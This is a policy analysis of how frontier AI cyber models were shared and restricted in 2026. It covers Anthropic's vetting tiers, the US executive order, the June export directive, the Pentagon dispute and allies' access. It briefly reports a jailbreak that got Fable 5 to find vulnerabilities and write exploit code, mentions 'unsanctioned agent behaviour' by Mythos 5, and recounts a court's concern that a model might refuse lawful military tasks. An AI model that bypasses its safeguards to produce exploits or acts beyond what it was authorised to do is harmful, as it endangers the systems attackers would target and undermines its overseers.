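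Anthropic concluded that it could safely share advanced hacking skills with more defenders. The test gives some support for that conclusion for Defense Access but none for Red Team Access, where the classifiers stopped nothing. The safety of Red Team Access depends on whom Anthropic admits, how well members protect their accounts and whether Anthropic's monitoring catches misuse in time.

A benchmark can't measure any of those things. To test the vetting, someone would have to submit forged applications and count how many Anthropic approves, or audit what approved members do. Even a low error rate matters in a large programme. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 organisations apply and 100 are impostors. Checks that catch 95 percent of the impostors would still let in five, and in the Red Team tier each could have up to 75 users. Vetting applicants also doesn't stop outsiders from getting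 in through a vendor, as happened with Mythos Preview.

### What members give up

Members of Anthropic's programme normally have to let the company retain their data to check for misuse. This is a serious demand in security work, because a tester's prompts may describe unrepaired flaws in a bank's network, and the stored records would be valuable to a thief. Organisations that are already exempt from retention for Anthropic's strongest models can join without it. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI warns that its permissive models may not be available to customers who want no data kept, especially if they connect through another company's platform.

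Developers will find it hard to avoid this monitoring if they want to admit thousands of strangers. When classifiers are weaker, the record of what a member did may be the only way to detect an attack. Anthropic could reduce the intrusion on members' privacy by limiting who can read the records and how long it keeps them.

Individuals have to show Anthropic a physical identity document, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. An open-source maintainer known only by a pseudonym must therefore reveal their real name to the company to get access. Organisations face technical requirements, and Red Team members need company-controlled devices, background checks and phishing-resistant logins. A large bank probably has all of these already, but a three-person testing firm may have to buy them.

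People who use a model through another company's software can have trouble applying. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the support forum of the programming tool Cursor, a developer of security apps complained that Claude Opus 4.8 had become nearly unusable. Anthropic's form sent the developer to Cursor, where a staff member replied that enterprise teams would get verification first. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem was. Anthropic has since set out a procedure for applying through outside platforms, but the platform must support the programme and supply an enrolment link.

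Security companies face a further restriction, since approval covers only work on their own systems. They need separate permission for each service they sell, and as of December they could not offer a product that let customers give the model their own instructions. There is a sound reason for this, since those customers would be using the model without having passed any checks. But Anthropic decides which security products may use its best model while selling a competing product built on the same model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August that business customers could run Mythos 5 in the company's own Claude Security tool.

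### Who can be refused

Published criteria weaken one source of the developer's power. An applicant that can prove it meets the requirements has less need to win over anyone at Anthropic, and one that fails can apply again after seven days. But Anthropic keeps the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that violates its policies, and it decides what counts as a violation. So a member that relies on the model for its daily work still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

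Foreign applicants may be rejected for reasons they cannot change, such as their country's laws. In October Anthropic said it considered the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, since a government could order a local company to use the model on its behalf, but Anthropic did not name any countries. By early December it had removed this explanation from the page, although it had made the list of evidence for applicants more detailed.

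Anthropic works with US officials to review every new applicant to the Specialized tier, which has the least restricted access. In October it said it was also working with them to increase the number of eligible organisations in the US and abroad. It did not explain what the officials check or whether they can veto an applicant. A European team that tests its own country's power grid must therefore go through a review involving American officials to get this level of access.

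## June 2026: the US government decides who may use new models

In April the White House had only objected to Anthropic's plans for expanding Glasswing, but in June the government went further. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to work with federal agencies to choose the first users of their strongest models. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners instead of the public, at the government's request.

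### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

By then Anthropic was already in court against another part of the government. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used Anthropic's model Claude but disagreed with the company over what the military could do with it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Under that clause, the military could use a model for anything the law allowed, and the developer could not add its own limits.

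On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Under the label, the Pentagon can also forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A software firm that serves both the Pentagon and a bank could then still use Claude for the bank, but not for the Pentagon.

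The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, kept working with Anthropic while Hegseth moved to remove the company from military workflows, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. This weakens the claim that Claude was too risky for the department's systems, although the NSA may have used it under conditions that the rest of the military could not match.

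Anthropic's relations with the Commerce Department were better at first. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the department's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had signed in 2024. These agreements were voluntary. The Pentagon dispute still affected the centre. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of running CAISI after four days. The Washington Post had reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

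### The executive order on covered frontier models

Trump had planned to sign the executive order in late May but cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, saying he disliked parts of the text and feared it would weaken the United States against China. Officials had considered requiring government approval of new models, and an earlier draft gave agencies 90 days to review a model. The order Trump signed on 2 June made participation voluntary and cut the review period to at most 30 days.

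The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), introduces the term "covered frontier model". Agencies measure a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold for coverage. The NSA director decides whether a particular model meets the threshold, after consulting other officials. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

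The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that will get early access.

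A developer may decline to do any of these things. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, though news reports often described them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October, the government could have it from 1 September, 30 days before the partners and 44 days before the public. The order does not limit how long partners may have the model before the public does.

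In return for this access, the government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and the developer's intellectual property. The order refers only to access, so a developer could presumably comply by running the model on its own computers without handing over the weights.

The order contains very little about who the trusted partners should be. Their early access is supposed to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no limit on their number, and does not require anyone to publish their names. It leaves open who decides if a developer wants a partner that officials oppose. A company left off the list could not sue on the basis of the order, which creates no legally enforceable rights.

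A separate part of the order directs CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to make it easier for federal, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure to get security tools, which can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". It names smaller organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. This partly addresses the complaint that Glasswing mostly served large suppliers, but it doesn't guarantee any hospital a place among the trusted partners.

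*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model, but under powers set out in a published law. The American threshold is classified, so outsiders can't check whether the NSA applies it to every developer in the same way. The secrecy has some justification, since publishing the tests could help a developer tune its model to score just below the threshold. But that doesn't explain why the order includes so little about how partners are chosen, because criteria for partners would not reveal how to build an exploit.

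### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that imposed export controls on both models.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. Bloomberg, which had seen a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (News Times, 2026). US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export", so the restrictions covered a Canadian working in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

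*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains the legal basis. Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without setting a general rule for the industry. He relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

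Mayer Brown found several parts of this unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and companies rely on those opinions. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked it. Although the military-intelligence rule applies only to particular countries, Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country, including allies.

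The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. An American business customer might have employees from a dozen countries using the same corporate contract. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everybody, though its older models stayed available.

Anthropic called the action a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening. The company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. The company argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak, new releases would almost stop, because nobody knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

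### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back

Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Anthropic's models, had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The finding was somewhat more serious than Anthropic's first statement had suggested, since that statement mentioned only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities.

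Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but several of the models were publicly available, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

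Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

The government partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a second letter from Lutnick, which lifted the licence requirement for more than 100 US institutions named in an annex, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. Everyone else still needed a licence, and Lutnick kept the right to change the terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies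 after block*.

The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for a few days American companies on the list could use the less restricted model while the public could not use the safer version. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access to Mythos 5 for the other Glasswing members, in the US and abroad.

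| Model | From 9 June | From 12 June | From 26 June | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public | No customers | No customers | Again from 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners | No customers | More than 100 US institutions | Not offered |
| GPT-5.6 | Not yet released | Not yet released | About 20 partners | From 9 July |

Alongside the return, Anthropic promised to give designated government agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help with the tests, warn officials about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing capacity for government testing and research. Anthropic said that part of this continued earlier work, so not all of it came from the negotiations. Still, Lutnick cited a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" in the same letter that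 restored access. Fortune (2026) also quotes him as saying that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a broader aim than fixing a jailbreak.

### GPT-5.6 and approval "customer by customer"

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic negotiated. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to stagger the launch, Quartz (2026) reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. The next day, Altman told employees in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Information.

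On 26 June about 20 partners received the model. OpenAI publicly described them as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", which is weaker than Altman's reported wording. Sharing a list would leave the choice to OpenAI, though officials could still object, whereas individual approval would let officials veto any customer. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) also describes the partners as individually approved. None of these accounts mentions officials rejecting a customer.

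OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to making it permanent, arguing that it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. In his memo, Altman called it "not our preferred long term model", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI presented the preview as a temporary step towards a wider release while it helped the administration develop the framework under the June order.

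CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz lists the model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity among the reasons for the scrutiny, so the review covered more than the hacking ability on which the order's threshold depends. Altman later told CNBC that OpenAI had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune reports that OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July and said the government's leadership had given it a green light.

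The 20 partners got access 13 days before the public, so most of them probably made only modest commercial gains. The procedure matters more, because OpenAI waited for permission to sell its product even though Trump's order explicitly did not authorize mandatory approval and the framework for voluntary cooperation did not exist yet. OpenAI had a strong reason to wait, since Anthropic, its main rival, had just lost two models overnight. But fear may not be the whole explanation, because a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown.

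### Which agencies had access

Access was uneven within the government too. The NSA had Mythos Preview by April, but CISA did not get it until June, even though Anthropic had briefed CISA before the April launch and the administration had wanted more federal agencies to test their networks with the model.

CISA helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend themselves, while the NSA protects national-security systems and spies on foreign ones. If the main purpose of early access was to repair civilian systems, CISA should have been among the first to get it. The delay in CISA's access also limited the help it could give others, because an agency that hasn't used a model can't easily advise a rural hospital on whether to adopt it.

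The NSA had been first to get access, but parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 when Anthropic shut it off under the June directive. The Commerce Department justified the directive on national security grounds, yet it took a defensive tool away from a national security agency. Better coordination between agencies might have prevented this. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

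The June order also gives the NSA two roles that could conflict. Its director decides which models count as covered, and the agency is also a customer with an interest in using them early and having enough computing capacity. A developer that needs a favourable decision from the director may find it hard to refuse the agency better terms.

### The security case and the objections to it

The strongest reason for the government's caution in June was that Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and only safeguards kept the public from using that model's hacking abilities. An easy and general way around the safeguards would have given those abilities to any criminal with an account, and officials who had just received Amazon's report could not immediately know how general the technique was. Pausing the model for a few days while experts checked would have been defensible.

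A ban on foreigners was a poor way to do that. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, Americans would still have had access to the model and its supposed defect. The ban also covered Mythos 5, whose users already worked under weaker safeguards and so had less need for a jailbreak.

Officials had another worry that fits Mythos 5 better. Semafor reported that they thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The Washington Examiner instead describes a concern that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Either version makes the limit on foreign users easier to understand, along with the order in which the models came back. Mythos 5 returned to American institutions once officials had settled who would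 get it, and Fable 5 returned after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. This explanation is an inference, because the government did not publish its evidence and Lutnick's first letter gave no reason.

Critics in Congress asked about the legal basis. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter sent to Lutnick on 18 June, described the directive as a significant new use of export-control powers with consequences for the wider AI industry. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were worried about how readily the government might intervene again. Mayer Brown said the directive's reasoning could apply to any company that sells security software over the internet. The firm suggested that the department could instead publish a control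 with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know when it applied.

Anthropic did not object to government control as such. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four points:

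- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first point if, as Anthropic's evidence indicates, weaker models could do the same work. An agreed scale would have given officials and the company something specific to argue about on 12 June. But Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all build or sell frontier models, and they benefit from a high threshold for recalls. The government would therefore need its own testers to check the scores.

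RUSI was more concerned with how officials made the decisions than with any single restriction. It argued that when a government treats access as a matter of national security, a few people decide out of public view who gets it. Without a shared standard, each developer must negotiate alone, and one that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk is in a weak position to refuse a "voluntary" request. RUSI also noted that trusted-partner status may be commercially valuable, since a security vendor can tell every customer that it is on a government-approved list.

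Defenders of the government can point to how briefly the restrictions lasted. A Commerce Department spokesman stressed that officials had acted on their concerns within two weeks. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days and the public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, both less than the 30 days the order allows for government access alone. For most users, the delay was an inconvenience. By the end, officials also had more information, and Anthropic had a stronger classifier. A later section discusses whether officials chose recipients for security or political reasons.

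### The framework and the lawsuits by December

The administration finished its framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but did not release it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), although a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked the administration to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large developers had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A company that knows the rules can plan its tests and release dates around them, while a smaller competitor that doesn't may discover a requirement only when its model is ready.

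The administration made a separate accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, they were to have minimum internal standards and would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. None of these milestones covers who gets a new model first.

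The government withdrew the export directive before any court had ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn it, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the law. Once the controls ended, a judge probably had little left to undo. The withdrawal also left the government's legal theory untested, and Lutnick or a successor could try it again on another model.

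Anthropic had mixed results in its cases against the Pentagon. It sued in two courts because the department had labelled it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) summarises both rulings. In August a federal court in California found one of the labels unlawful and unconstitutional, holding that the government had used it to retaliate against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

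On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that the law required evidence of malice. The majority accepted that the company may have had "noble intentions" but ruled on its conduct regardless of its motives. Anthropic trained Claude, built restrictions into it and could in theory change it through updates, so the judges found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the model would refuse a task the military considered lawful and necessary. They also saw no conflict with the California decision, since the two cases concerned different laws.

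This reasoning could affect other developers, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and can update them. In its 13 October request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gave Defense Secretary Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also complained that Hegseth had not given it the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required.

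The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the full court had not decided whether to hear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court overturns the remaining label, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but other federal agencies can still use the model.

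## Foreign governments seeking access

The export directive of 12 June cut off America's allies along with everyone else abroad. Many of them had wanted Mythos since April, and ORF Middle East, a think tank, describes urgent requests and meetings that spring. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, publicly called for European access. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, held an emergency meeting on 23 April and told banks to coordinate their response to the threat. In Singapore, the minister Tan Kiat How told parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access to Mythos and that nobody should assume it would always get new models early. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, worried instead that uncontrolled release of such models would endanger the financial system.

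These governments wanted access for different purposes. A testing body such as the UK's AISI measures what a model can do, often before release. A user runs the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems. Testing helps a government judge the danger but doesn't fix those flaws. AISI had Mythos Preview in April, but no European bank had it in mid-June, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*.

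The European Union wanted access for both evaluation and defence. Its AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it under the AI Act, but RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to cooperate because the office is also their regulator. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was seeking a place in Project Glasswing, whose members use the model for defence.

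### Who received the models

AISI's access is well documented. The Free Press Journal notes that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. AISI later published findings on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, so it evidently tested that model too.

Australia's case shows how easily a briefing can be mistaken for access. In April a government spokesperson said Australia was "working with" companies like Anthropic to learn about new vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Australia joins countries trialing Claude Mythos* called this a trial in its headline, but the article said the government might only be receiving information. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* says Anthropic had reportedly briefed Australian agencies without giving them the model, which it had supplied only to the American and British governments.

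Australia got access through the Glasswing expansion of 2 June. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also handles cyber defence, told Information Age that the expansion included the Australian government and private companies. Anthropic confirmed that Australian organisations would get access but didn't name them.

The evidence for most other countries is thinner. Anthropic said only that the new members came from more than 15 countries. The list of countries comes from the Financial Times, which cited one person familiar with the matter, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The Free Press Journal credits a similar list to Anthropic's announcement, but the announcement names no countries.

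| Recipient of Mythos Preview | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing, from April | Results of its tests |
| Australian government bodies and companies | Defence, selected in June | The Australian Signals Directorate and Anthropic confirmed it |
| NATO | Defence, selected in June | Financial Times report |
| ENISA | Defence, selected in June | Financial Times report; terms still under negotiation at the time |
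| Samsung, SK Telecom and SK Hynix in South Korea | Defence, selected in June | Financial Times report |
| Swift and Euroclear, which handle payment messages and settle securities trades from Belgium | Defence, selected in June | Financial Times report |
| Unnamed organisations in Japan, India, France and Germany | Defence, selected in June | Financial Times report |

Anthropic checked each member's security before giving it access to the model, and the directive came only ten days after the announcement, so some of the foreign members may not have had time to start using it.

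### What the June suspension meant for allies

The EU had access for the shortest time. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost access within days. The directive named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its older models stayed available. Press reports often call every version "Mythos", so it is unclear whether this allowed foreign Glasswing members to keep using Mythos Preview.

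Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the stated fear was of Chinese and Russian intelligence services, but the ban also covered allies. The European Commission replied that security was a shared concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners.

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, delegates talked to Lutnick about an exemption for "trusted partners". Diplomats told Reuters that these partners could be countries or companies. If a country qualified, its government might decide which hospitals and banks got access first, but if companies qualified, American officials or Anthropic would decide.

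French President Emmanuel Macron appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy US AI if someone could shut it off at any moment. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* also quotes Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, as saying that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected. Her argument supports access for the few institutions that American banks depend on, since a successful attack on a European clearing house could cause losses in New York. It gives Washington much less reason to help a municipal water company in Portugal.

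The summit produced no scheme. When Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June, every institution on the approved list was American. In the meantime, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had issued a joint warning about frontier AI. Four of the five countries had just lost access to the newest American models. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea compromite sisteme guvernamentale și private în câteva luni*, citing CNN, reports that the agencies expected the technology to transform both attack and defence within months and told governments and companies to "act now".

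The controls probably did little direct damage to foreign networks, since they ended after 18 days and repairs often take longer than that. But allies learned that they could lose access overnight through no fault of their own. Chatham House adds that excluding foreign safety institutes leaves everyone, including the United States, with less evidence about the models, and does not make the United States any better prepared for a cross-border crisis.

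### Britain loses its place as a tester

AISI's position weakened on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

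Officials were more worried in private. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times report, says that only vetted American organisations received Mythos 5.1 at first. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out, but nobody had confirmed this, and Anthropic declined to comment on the decision. At launch, Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, which suggests that American officials had some say over foreign access. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment, reported in August, of what losing access to new models would mean for Britain.

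The problem then appeared to spread to OpenAI. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

Foreign defenders got another way to seek access in October, when Anthropic opened its verification programme to applicants for Mythos 5.1. But the company's caution about military and intelligence customers could hurt the chances of NATO and the Australian Signals Directorate if they applied as newcomers.

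### Pax Silica and priority for the Five Eyes

The State Department said the restrictions were compatible with its plans for allies. In late June The National asked it whether they contradicted Pax Silica, an American initiative to build coalitions with other countries on AI. A representative said American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition was built on that understanding.

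The two aims can be compatible if members of the coalition get access that outsiders don't. But under the June directive, a company in a Pax Silica country needed the same licence as a company anywhere else, so membership didn't help it get access to those two models. The State Department's answer explains why the United States might restrict technology, but not why it would restrict its partners' access.

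In November, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, said that Australia should get priority access to the most capable American AI tools, and that the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, an aggregator's summary of a newspaper interview, reports that she also wanted a unified "Western stack" of software. She thought the administration's position might shift now that Democrats had won a majority in Congress.

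The Five Eyes suit an allocator worried about leaks, because their agencies already share secrets and have procedures for protecting them. But the group leaves out some of the places where damage would spread furthest. Swift and Euroclear are in Belgium, and Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for much of the world, are in South Korea. Trahan also did not specify what priority would mean in practice. Australia could receive a model on the same day as American companies, or only before Japan. A promise of access before Japan would not have helped on 12 June.

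### What states can offer in return

A government that can't rely on friendly relations to get access can try to trade for it. But either the developer or the US government, acting through the developer, can break a promise of access, so a bargain is credible only if both would lose something by breaking it.

Britain's main asset is AISI's skill at testing. An independent result can help a developer find weaknesses and persuade customers that its safeguards work. RUSI expects outside evaluators to need deeper access as models become more sophisticated, which makes good testers more valuable but also makes giving them access riskier. But a developer loses little by withdrawing that access. In September, Anthropic could still rely on CAISI and other American testers, and Britain had no obvious way to punish it. Refusing to test the next model would only have hurt AISI, whose expertise depends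 on working with the newest systems.

Hosting data centres could give a foreign government more leverage. Leicht proposes that allies offer American companies cheap energy and favourable building terms in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. If a company broke the guarantee, the host could cut off power to its data centre, making the building useless. If the US government ordered the company to break the guarantee, officials would face angry American firms with money at stake abroad.

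Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $10 billion on such a data centre, including $6 billion on chips it could move elsewhere. Losing the site would cost it the other $4 billion. If another customer offered $500 million a year more for the same computing capacity, the company would need eight years to recover that loss, so it would have good reason to keep its word. But a company that ignored an order from Washington could face criminal penalties and lose its business at home, which is worth far more than $4 billion. The guarantee therefore protects the host well against a better offer from another customer, but much less well against the kind of order that Anthropic received in June.

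Leicht's answer depends on lobbying, which may have helped in June. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration to object, and the controls ended within the month, although Anthropic's new safeguards and promises to the government may have mattered more. A host could also ask the company to fight in court. RUSI notes that Microsoft has publicly promised European customers that it would litigate if a government ordered it to suspend its services there. But a lawsuit takes months, and Anthropic switched off its models within a day.

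Cutting the power would also hurt the host country by ending local jobs and tax revenue, and it might remove computing capacity that the country's own companies use. Investors would ask for better terms in advance to cover the risk of a shutdown. Still, some countries are well placed to make the threat. Anthropic is considering Australia as a second location for training its models, according to HeadTopics. A training centre might give Australia more leverage than one that only answers users' requests, because interrupting it would delay the company's next model. It would also hold valuable model weights outside the United States, which gives American officials a reason to oppose it or demand control over its security.

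Countries without spare energy could offer safety commitments in exchange for access. Under what some policy writers call strategic benefit-sharing, the United States would give other states some of the gains from advanced AI if they made commitments that keep everyone safer. A partner might secure its data centres, stop chip smuggling and agree not to release models that help people build weapons. It would then get monitored access to a hosted American model, perhaps one generation behind the best. The supplier could limit the model's speed, block dangerous requests and cut the partner off if it broke its commitments.

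That last feature protects the supplier but weakens its promise. The United States could end access in an afternoon, while a country that had closed its own AI programme would need years to rebuild it. The two sides could reduce the imbalance by moving in small steps, with the partner pausing its programme before dismantling it. They could also deposit money with a third party, which would pay it to the other side if one defaulted. Handing over the model weights would be harder to reverse, but it would shift power to the recipient and give thieves another target. None of these measures would bind a country so far ahead in AI that it no longer feared any penalty. The scheme could even encourage a government to start a risky AI programme to be paid for stopping it.

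In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that an international agency check each country's rules for frontier AI, and that only countries that pass be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Chips are a more durable reward than hosted access because they keep working after a quarrel, although the seller can refuse to supply the next generation. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, so a refusal would be hard to get around. Some of those companies are in allied countries, such as ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could in theory threaten to restrict sales of these machines, but doing so would cost ASML, the country's most valuable company, a great deal.

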